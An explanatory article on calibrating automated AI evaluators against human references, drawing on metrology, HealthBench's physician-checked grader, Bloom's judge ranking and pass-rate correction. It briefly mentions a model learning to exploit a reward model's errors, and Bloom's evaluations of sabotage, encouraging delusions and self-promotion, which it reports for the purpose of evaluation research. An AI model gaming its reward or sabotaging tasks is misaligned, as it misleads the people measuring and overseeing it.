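# Automated evaluators and classifiers as calibrated instruments for scoring AI systems

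## What calibrating an automated evaluator means, and what a reference must satisfy

An automated evaluator is a trained model that scores the output of another AI system. When a developer reports that 72% of a chatbot's answers passed a test, an evaluator may well have graded them, because a test can include many thousands of answers and human grading is slow and expensive. The 72% is then the share of answers the evaluator passed, which may differ from the share that were good. To work out how many were good, we need to know how often the evaluator passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

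Evaluators take several forms. A judge is a language model prompted to score an output or choose between two. A grader is the judge that a benchmark or evaluation tool specifies as its official scorer. A classifier sorts text or images into categories, such as toxic and harmless, usually with a score attached. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons between outputs to give an output a number, and developers mostly use it to train other models. All of these are measuring instruments, since they take in an item and return a value, and all of them make errors. To learn about the errors, someone has to compare the evaluator's scores with a reference. The reference may be a set of human labels (people's ratings that everyone agrees to treat as correct), a set of verified answers, or the scores of another model.

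### Calibration as metrologists define it

Metrology, the science of measurement, has worked on this problem for far longer than AI research has. Its standard vocabulary, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines calibration as a two-step operation (JCGM, 2012). The first step establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of standards, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement result.

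A kitchen scale is a simple example. In step one, someone places certified weights of 100, 200 and 500 grams on the scale and records readings of 103, 203 and 503. In step two, a cook weighs some flour, reads 253, and subtracts 3 to get 250 grams. The uncertainty in that result comes from the uncertainty stated on the weights' certificate and the scatter of the readings.

For a judge, the first step needs a calibration set of items that have both a human label and the judge's score. Comparing the two shows how often the judge passes answers that people called good and how often it passes answers they called bad. The second step uses those rates in a short correction formula to convert "72% passed" into an estimate of the share of good answers, with an interval around it. JCGM notes that people often think the first step alone is calibration. An evaluation that reports how well its judge agrees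 with people, but then gives the uncorrected pass rate, has done only the first step.

Calibration is also different from adjustment, which means changing the instrument so that it gives the desired readings. Rewriting a judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human labels is adjustment. According to the JCGM vocabulary, an instrument usually needs calibrating again after an adjustment, and a given reference material can be used in a given measurement for either calibration or quality assurance, but not both. Error rates measured on the labels that guided the prompt's rewriting will be too low, so they should be measured on fresh labels.

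A reference is usually checked against another reference. A shop's scale is checked against a set of working weights, the working weights against a national standard, and the national standard against the definition of the unit. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each adding to the uncertainty, connects it to the reference. A judge's verdicts might be checked against the labels of paid contractors, the contractors' labels against those of experts, and the experts' labels against a written rubric. Suppose the judge matches the contractors on 90% of pass-or-fail items and the contractors match the experts on 90%. The judge's agreement with the experts could then be anywhere from 80%, if the two sets of disagreements never overlap, to 100%, if they fall on the same items, and narrowing that range requires comparing the judge with the experts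 directly.

Two of JCGM's notes on traceability apply well to automated evaluators. A description of the reference must include when it was used, because references change. Traceability also doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made. Even a sound traceability chain can't reduce uncertainty below a minimum that JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, which comes from the limited detail in the definition of the thing measured. If a rubric asks for "helpful" answers but doesn't specify whether a correct but curt answer counts, two careful experts can disagree, and collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

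A verdict on a single answer is closer to what metrologists call a nominal property, which has categories but no amounts, than to a quantity such as mass. The 2012 vocabulary deals with nominal properties only in passing. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out for a vote between April and July 2026, has a chapter on them, with entries for the calibration and traceability of "examinations", the counterpart of measurements. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) also record a November 2025 workshop on AI, where participants listed the uncertainty of AI classification tasks among the relevant topics. Metrologists have therefore started to extend calibration from quantities to nominal properties, though their terms for this were still in draft in mid-2026.

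### The machine-learning sense of the word

Machine-learning researchers use "calibrated" differently, to describe a model whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated judge gives each of many answers a 90% chance of being correct, about 90% of them are correct.

A judge can be calibrated in either sense without being calibrated in the other. If 80 of 100 answers are good and a judge assigns each one an 80% probability of being good, its probabilities match the frequencies exactly, but its scores don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Another judge might assign 60% to answers that turn out good 90% of the time, and 30% to answers that turn out good 10% of the time. Its probabilities are badly off, but anyone who knows those two rates can read 60% as 90% and 30% as 10%, and that conversion table is a usable calibration in the metrologist's sense. Many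 judges return only a pass or fail, without a probability, so only the metrologist's sense applies to them. That sense is also the one that matters for a reported pass rate.

### A hundred answers

Suppose people label 100 answers and a judge scores the same 100, with these (invented) results:

| | People say good | People say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 16 | 28 |
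| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge's pass rate is 72%, and the true rate, taking the human labels as true, is 80%. Sensitivity, the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, is 68 of 80, or 85%. Specificity, the share of truly bad answers that it fails, is 16 of 20, or 80%. (Both terms come from medical testing. In JCGM's vocabulary, "sensitivity" instead means the change in an instrument's reading per unit of change in the thing measured.) Raw agreement, the share of all answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict, is 84 of 100 (68 plus 16), or 84%.

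Raw agreement is the most natural figure to report, but it doesn't show how a judge's errors divide between failing good answers and passing bad ones, which a reader needs to interpret the pass rate. A second judge, scoring another 100 answers, might pass 58 of 60 good answers and 14 of 40 bad ones. Like the first judge, it passes 72% of answers and agrees with people on 84 of 100. But the true rate is 60% for this set, compared with 80% for the first, because most of the first judge's 16 errors were good answers it failed, while most of the second's were bad answers it passed. With 72 passes and 16 errors in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 88%, depending on how the errors divide.

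Raw agreement is more misleading when most answers are good. Suppose people call 95 of 100 answers good, and a "judge" is one line of code that passes everything. Its raw agreement is 95%. The judge from the table, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, would reach only about 85% on the same answers, although it can tell good from bad fairly well and the line of code cannot do so at all. Sensitivity and specificity show the difference, because the line of code has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Youden's J combines the two into a single number by adding them and subtracting 1. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a judge without errors. The judge from the table gets 0.65. The line of code gets 0, as does a random process that passes 95% of answers without looking at them, even though that process would agree with people about 90% of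 the time.

These rates are estimates too. The specificity of 80% is based on only 20 bad answers, and a standard 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%. With only five bad answers, the figure would be close to guesswork. Measuring a judge's specificity requires enough bad answers, which are hard to collect from a good system because it produces few of them.

### Seven conditions for a reference

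The rates in the table were calculated as if the human labels were correct. If the labels are wrong, every rate based on them is wrong too, and if they are right only for some other kind of answer, so are the rates. The seven conditions below combine metrology practice with the literature on evaluating AI systems, and no standards body has issued them in this form.

1. *Stability.* The reference should give the same value to the same item from one year to the next, because otherwise a change in the comparison could come from either side. Producers of reference materials for laboratories store sample units and test them at intervals. The testing instrument may wander in the meantime and make a sound material look unstable, so some producers move units into cold storage at different dates and then measure them all together. Among references for AI, a stored file of labels is stable, and so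 is a pinned version of a model, one that its users can identify exactly enough to run the same weights again. A model behind a web interface may not be, since its operator can retrain it without notice, as happened with Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity.

2. *An assigned value with a stated uncertainty.* Without a value there is nothing to be right or wrong about, and without an uncertainty nobody can tell a real discrepancy from noise. JCGM gives the example of a buffer solution with a pH of 7.072 and a standard uncertainty of 0.006. Another of its examples is human serum with no assigned cholesterol value, which can show whether a laboratory gets the same reading twice but not whether the reading is correct. Unlabelled answers have the same limited use: they can show that a judge contradicts itself. A label that five raters gave unanimously and one that they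 gave by three votes to two also differ in uncertainty, and a file that stores only the majority verdict has thrown that away.

3. *Accuracy greater than that of the instrument.* Errors in the reference look exactly like errors in the instrument. A common rule in industrial calibration asks for a standard with no more than a quarter of the uncertainty of the device under test. If human raters are wrong on 10% of items, a flawless judge will show 90% agreement with them, while a judge that reproduces their mistakes will show 100%. This condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because a judge may come to make fewer mistakes than the people who label its calibration set.

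4. *Independence from the systems scored.* Errors that the reference shares with the thing it checks cancel out in the comparison. Two steel rulers in a hot room both lengthen, and laid side by side they still match. A reference model that comes from the same family as the system under test, or that learned from that system's outputs, may share its blind spots and so approve its mistakes.

5. *Representativeness.* The relation between score and reference has to hold for the items that people will go on to score, and it may hold only for the items in the calibration set. Laboratory medicine has a related property, commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, put it simply: the same amount of the substance should produce the same response in the reference material and in routine samples, across different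 measuring systems. They stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of measurement procedures. Blood glucose meters show how badly this can go. In *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, the researchers tried three kinds of control material on five meters. Whole-blood samples that they prepared themselves behaved like patients' blood on three or four of the five, depending on the concentration. Commercial control materials and pooled serum gave inconclusive or failing results on all five, so a meter's error on those liquids is a poor guide to its error on patients. In the same way, a judge's error rates on short factual answers from one model may not hold for long advisory answers from another.

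6. *Resolution.* The reference has to register differences as small as the ones in dispute. A scale that shows whole grams cannot check a jeweller's scale that shows milligrams. Labels of pass and fail cannot check whether a judge's 7 out of 10 really beats its 6. The number of labels sets a limit as well: with 100 labelled answers and a pass rate near 72%, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, too coarse to separate a system at 72% from one at 74%.

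7. *Durability.* A reference has to survive its own use, or allow a replacement that behaves the same way. Vials of serum run out, and the problem of the next batch is serious enough that Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch*, devote guidance to it. Working weights wear, so laboratories retire or recheck them after a set time or number of uses. Labels wear out differently. Once a test and its answers are public, developers may train on them, by accident or otherwise, and a system that trains against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors.

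A reference can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. A frozen model is stable but may be inaccurate. Fresh expert labels may be accurate and representative, but the same experts might label the same items differently next year.

### The platinum kilogram

The best-known reference that nobody could check is a piece of platinum-iridium in a safe near Paris. From 1889 to 2019, one kilogram was by definition the mass of that object, as a caption to *the International Prototype of the Kilogram* explains. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which kept the prototype, also held six official copies and occasionally compared them with it. Over the decades, the copies seemed to grow heavier than the original.

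Comparing two weights shows only the difference between their masses, so a growing difference could mean that the prototype was losing mass, the copies were gaining it, or both. The fact that six copies had diverged from the prototype was only weak evidence that the prototype had changed. The copies were made of the same alloy as the prototype and were stored and cleaned the same way, so they could all have changed for the same reason. The definition couldn't settle the question because it set the prototype's mass at exactly one kilogram, whatever happened to the metal. According to the caption, no one really knows why the masses diverged.

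More precise weighing could not show whether the prototype or its copies had changed. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that BIPM cleaned and reweighed all seven prototypes, and that repeated weighings scattered by only 0.4 micrograms. The differences between the prototype and its copies had changed by an average of 1 microgram since the previous round, which ended in 1992, so the earlier trend had not continued. However, the working standards, which BIPM used to calibrate other countries' weights, had all lost mass relative to the prototype, and the unit that BIPM maintained in practice was off by 35 micrograms. BIPM had used the working standards while the prototypes stayed in the safe, so wear is a plausible explanation, but the campaign's first report left the analysis for later.

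Metrologists needed a reference that did not share the prototype's metal or its history. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, and laboratories realise the definition by unrelated methods. In one comparison in BIPM's *CIPM MRA Comparison Reports*, six of the ten participants used Kibble balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used spheres of silicon-28, whose mass follows from a count of their atoms. The results of such comparisons still differ slightly, so the laboratories use an agreed consensus value and revise it. The third consensus value, in force from 1 March 2026, is 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), a change of 5 micrograms from the second. A laboratory that reports a mass that precisely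 has to know which consensus value it is based on.

A judge and a panel of human raters can drift apart, as the copies and the prototype did. If their agreement falls from 84% to 78% over a year, we can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the operator changed the judge, the raters became stricter, or the answers became harder to score.

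## Checking a grader against experts: HealthBench and Bloom

A benchmark that uses a language model as its official scorer needs evidence that the model's scores resemble those qualified people would give. For HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models answer health questions, OpenAI checked the scorer against physicians' judgements and released those judgements with the test. Anthropic's researchers ran a much smaller check of the same kind for Bloom, a tool that generates and scores tests of model behaviour.

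### How HealthBench marks an answer

*ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares the design of its Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench's, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes one thing that a good answer should contain or avoid, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" are used in many.

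The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met or not met. An answer's score is the sum of points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking how long the pain has lasted, 4 for plain language, and −5 for giving an overconfident diagnosis. An answer that gives the ambulance advice in plain language but includes an overconfident diagnosis earns 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 points out of 20, or 0.45. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

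This design replaces one hard question (how good is the answer?) with a dozen easier yes-or-no questions, so the grader can be checked on those decisions.

### The physicians' judgements, and two ways to measure agreement

OpenAI had physicians judge the same cases as the grader, where each case is one response paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Of these cases, 94.1% have verdicts from exactly two physicians.

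The physicians judged that the response met the criterion in 77% of cases, so a grader that passes everything would again have high raw agreement with them. Researchers mostly use two measures that don't give such a grader a high score.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. In the earlier table of a hundred answers, the judge passed 72% and people called 80% good. Unrelated verdicts would both be favourable 57.6% of the time (0.72 × 0.80) and both unfavourable 5.6% of the time (0.28 × 0.20), so $p_e$ is 63.2%. The observed agreement was 84%, so kappa is 20.8/36.8, or about 0.57. The line of code that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

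Macro F1 measures agreement separately for each verdict and averages the two results. For "good", F1 is twice the number of answers both raters call good, divided by the number the judge calls good plus the number people call good. In the same table that is 136/152, or 0.89. For "bad" it is 32/48, or 0.67, so the macro F1 is 0.78. The line of code gets only 0.49 on its 95 good answers and 5 bad ones, because the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

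Both measures stay the same if you swap the judge's scores with the human scores. This makes them convenient for comparing a grader with a physician, but they don't show whether the grader is too lenient or too harsh, so they can't replace sensitivity and specificity for correcting a pass rate.

### GPT-4.1 beside the physicians

GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, compared with about 0.44 for a grader that marks every criterion as met. Borgohain and Mariathas report that macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, such as emergency referrals. Assuming two physicians per case, the totals in the file imply a macro F1 between physicians of roughly 0.68 over all themes. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

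A stricter approach compares the grader with each physician separately. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked 159 responses without seeing one another's verdicts. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. They would accept their automated grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' mean. The quartile threshold is fairly low, because with only three physicians it falls between the worst score and the middle one.

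Disagreement between physicians also limits how high any grader can score. In HealthBench's file, the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. When two physicians split, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other. In 1,000 cases with two physicians each, about 225 would be splits, so even a grader that matched every unanimous pair would contradict about 225 of the 2,000 judgements. Its agreement could not exceed about 89%, and its macro F1 could not exceed about 0.86. The practical limit is lower, because some pairs will have agreed on a borderline case by luck. A grader with better clinical judgement than either physician would lose marks in these cases, and the file could not be used to tell its better verdicts from mistakes.

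Borgohain and Mariathas think the 0.709 mostly reflects this ceiling and not a weakness in GPT-4.1. The arithmetic only partly supports them, because splits alone would still leave room for a better grader to score higher, though perhaps not by much.

The reference is also weak on representativeness, one of the seven conditions, because the physicians judged only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the criteria the grader applies are specific to a conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to the AI summaries that Google shows above search results, and only 6,152 of the 41,180 criteria (15%) were consensus criteria. The grader might do better on conversation-specific criteria, because they often name a concrete fact to look for, or worse, because they can require specialist knowledge.

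### Which graders are in use now

In practice, HealthBench still uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* kept the original model, prompt and settings, even though OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. Keeping the old grader makes new scores comparable with old ones. The successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' real conversations, and its official grader is GPT-5.4. *InclusionMed* (2026) adds that HealthBench Professional's scoring adjusts for answer length. OpenAI changed the cases and the grader together, so comparing scores on the two benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the new grader.

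Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, directly compare two graders on their own company's medical system, which scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional when graded by GPT-5.4 and 0.659 when graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.1-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.7-point lead they report over OpenAI's best system, ChatGPT for Clinicians. Their system runs on Gemini models, so the higher score came from a grader in the same family. The grader and the system may miss the same errors, or Gemini may be a more lenient grader in general, and results from one system are not enough to tell which.

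### Bloom: ranking candidate judges on 40 transcripts

In Bloom, a researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions, and one or more language models invent scenarios and play the user's part. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour, whereas HealthBench's grader makes yes-or-no decisions. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

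Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 candidate judge models score the same transcripts. They compared the candidates by Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces scores with ranks and measures how well the two orders match. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties the formula is

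$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank five transcripts from 1 to 5 and a judge swaps the second and third, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Rank correlation ignores how high the scores are, which matters here because the elicitation rate depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose people give five transcripts 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge scores each one two points higher. The rank correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate is 20% by the human scores and 60% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting scores into low, medium and high. Their top-ranked judge agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores, and the few cases where one rated a transcript low and the other rated it high showed no systematic error.

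That judge was Claude Opus 4.1, with a correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers considered most of the others acceptable but found OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model and o4-mini less suitable.

I would not put much weight on the order of the top two.

With 40 transcripts, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. Both judges scored the same transcripts, so the difference between them is somewhat more certain than these separate intervals imply. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompt by studying these two models' mistakes, which they acknowledge probably helped both. They finalised the prompt before writing the labels, so the labels did not influence it, but the people who built the judge also wrote the labels it was checked against. The 40 transcripts cover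 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, which is too few to show that the judge works for any particular behaviour.

### From agreement to validity

An instrument is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Agreement with experts is evidence of validity, but a judge can agree closely with experts without measuring what it is meant to measure.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public sets of paired answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that explains only part of the gap, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With no ties and an even split between the two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

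Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. At least for that model, matching people's preferences was a poor guide to spotting errors. Two other judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again (a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95), yet both strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time, although the researchers presented every pair in both orders, which should have produced an even split.

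*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a valid judge. The first is invariance, which means that the verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't change the property being judged. The second is construct sensitivity, which means that the verdict should change when an edit does change that property. (This is different from the sensitivity defined earlier.) A judge that returns "pass" for everything has perfect invariance and no construct sensitivity, so a test of consistency alone would rate it highly.

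The researchers applied this to judging whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A verdict should stay the same when the claim's clauses are reordered, but change when a finding is extended from one river basin to all basins or the word "may" is deleted. Three people checked which edits made a claim stronger or broader, and the researchers kept only edits where the majority confirmed the intended effect. Averaged over seven judges, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, and for 21% of deleted hedges. Each verdict depends on whether a graded score passes a threshold, and a score can change without crossing it, so the judges may have detected more of the changes than 31.9% suggests.

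Chen and colleagues argue that existing label sets can hide this failure. They had simple models predict which of two answers was labelled better from surface features alone, such as length. The models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Guessing would get about 50% on an even two-way choice. In RewardBench, another of the sets, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore get some of its agreement with the labels by favouring the right length.

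This result undermines the inference that a judge that agrees with the labels is assessing quality, but it holds only for paired answers. The same sets looked sound when the models received one answer at a time. Predictable labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested also matched 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's votes, excluding ties. That is well above 67%, so surface form probably doesn't account for all of their agreement.

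### A planted error in a HealthBench answer

HealthBench has another problem that would remain even if the grader marked every criterion perfectly. For *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied answers to 500 HealthBench questions and added one medical error to each copy, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric and grader.

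The most common outcome was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the altered copy 59.9% of the time, where 50% would mean the score carried no information about the error. The result was close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. Dosage errors and wrong numerical thresholds were among the least detected, though the reviewers unanimously agreed that some of these errors mattered.

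The main cause was missing criteria. If no criterion mentions the dose, a safe dose and a dangerous one get the same score, even if the grader answers every question correctly. OpenAI's comparison with physicians could not have revealed this, because the physicians answered the same questions as the grader. The errors were planted, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors, so the study doesn't show how often scores are misleading in practice. It does show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer contains no serious mistake.

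A rubric's criteria can also be wrong for the place where people use it. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. On the modified criteria, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts differed from those under a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same material again. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so someone looking only at the leaderboard would have missed most of these changes.

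### The case for relying on experts anyway

Many health questions have no verified answer, and expert judgement is usually a better reference than the alternatives. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites an emergency-medicine benchmark on which physicians gave exactly the same final-diagnosis score only 52.6% of the time, and argues that clinical graders should be expected to match the level of agreement between clinicians, not to be perfect. Farrow and colleagues also treat clinical review as the gold standard, despite their findings about rubrics.

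This reply seems right but limited. Critics of agreement also depend on it. Chen and colleagues needed three annotators to decide which edits changed a claim, and those annotators agreed on 85% of pairwise comparisons. The disagreement is about what to ask the experts. Having them mark a ready-made criterion tests whether the grader can apply it. Having them compare whole answers can also reveal an error that no criterion mentions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a separate panel of physicians who compared model responses with ones that other physicians wrote.

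Another way to test a grader is to create a difference in behaviour deliberately and check whether the scores reflect it. To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

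## Correcting a judge's pass rate with a human-labelled sample

A sample of human labels can be used both to measure how closely a judge agrees with people and to correct the judge's pass rate. The correction is the second step of calibration as metrologists define it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a way to calculate an interval around the corrected rate. This interval is often wide, and sometimes wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

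### From the pass rate to the true rate

A judge's passes are a mixture of good answers that it rightly passed and bad answers that it wrongly passed. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the expected pass rate is

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it scores 1,000 answers, half of which are good. It passes 450 of the 500 good answers and 150 of the 500 bad ones. Its pass rate is 60%, although the true rate is 50%.

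Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives a straight line:

$$p = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta$$

The slope is Youden's J, which is 0.6 for this judge. A system with no good answers would still score 30%, and a perfect system would score 90%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%. The pass rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so a system with 95% good answers scores only 87%. Two systems with true rates of 50% and 60% would score 60% and 66%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. The systems are still ranked correctly, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both systems' answers.

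Solving for $\theta$, and putting in estimates for the unknown quantities, gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

where $\hat J$ is the estimate of Youden's J. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6, or 50%. The estimator needs a J above zero, and it can return impossible values. A pass rate of 27% would give −5%, because even a system with no good answers should score 30% with this judge. Lee and colleagues cut such results off at 0 or 100%. A result far outside the range is also a warning that the error rates may be wrong for these answers.

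### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each has sampling error. With $n$ test answers, $m_0$ calibration items that people labelled bad and $m_1$ that they labelled good, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\,(1-\theta)^2 + \frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\,\theta^2\right]$$

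The first term comes from testing the system on a limited number of answers. The second comes from uncertainty in the specificity and is larger when many answers are bad, because only bad answers can produce false passes. The third comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity and is larger when many answers are good. Dividing by J squared inflates all three, because the correction divides any error in the pass rate by J. With a J of 0.6, an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate.

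Suppose the example judge scores 1,000 test answers, the calibration sample has 100 items of each label, and the true pass rate is 50%. The specificity term contributes 53% of the variance, the test answers 24% and the sensitivity term 23%. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs about 10 points either side of 50%. Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% plus or minus 3 points. That interval is less than a third as wide, but it doesn't include the true rate.

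Scoring more answers with the judge hardly narrows the interval. Even with an unlimited test set, it would still extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one error to each calibration group before estimating the rates. They also make a similar adjustment to the pass rate and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval is 39% to 60%. They simulated the same judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates between 0 and 100%, and the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Except at a few true rates, the uncorrected interval almost never contained it.

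### Dividing the labels between good and bad answers

Since the two error rates contribute unequally, an equal split of the calibration labels is usually not the best one. When both error rates are small, the interval is shortest at roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}$$

Lee and colleagues' procedure uses a pilot of about ten good and ten bad items to get rough error rates, then uses the formula to divide the rest of the labelling budget between the two groups. For the example, the formula gives 107 bad items and 93 good ones, which barely changes the interval. The split matters more when the true rate is high. If 90% of answers are good, the same judge passes 84%, and the formula gives 50 bad items and 150 good ones, which narrows the interval from ±9.7 points to ±8.4.

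It is hard to choose the split between good and bad answers in the labelled sample, because nobody knows an answer's true label until a person has read it. To find 100 bad answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, raters would have to label about 1,000 answers, which would be enough to estimate the true pass rate very well without a judge. Picking answers that the judge failed is quicker but distorts the error rates, because the sample then contains too few of the bad answers that the judge passed. A developer could also write bad answers or collect them from weaker systems, but the judge may detect those more easily than a strong system's mistakes. Choosing the split is therefore most practical when a stock of labelled answers already exists.

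### The Chatbot Arena test

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, the share of votes it won against randomly chosen opponents. The test covered six older models, with win rates from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the voted pairs for calibration and hid the votes on the rest.

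The uncorrected win rates were off for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while GPT-4's true lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1, was 6.4 points.

Rankings improved with some judges and got worse with another:

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Full ranking correct, uncorrected | Full ranking correct, corrected |
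|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors rarely changed the order of the six models, so correcting them with few labels mostly added noise. The correction helped when there were four times as many calibration labels. This test gives little evidence of how the correction performs when the calibration and test pairs differ, because both were drawn at random from the same data.

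The researchers also compared the corrected judge with simply having people label a random sample of the test answers. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can have a smaller variance than one from the same number of human labels alone, even with unlimited test answers. At 0.9, the judge reduces the variance if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they assessed this way, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers.

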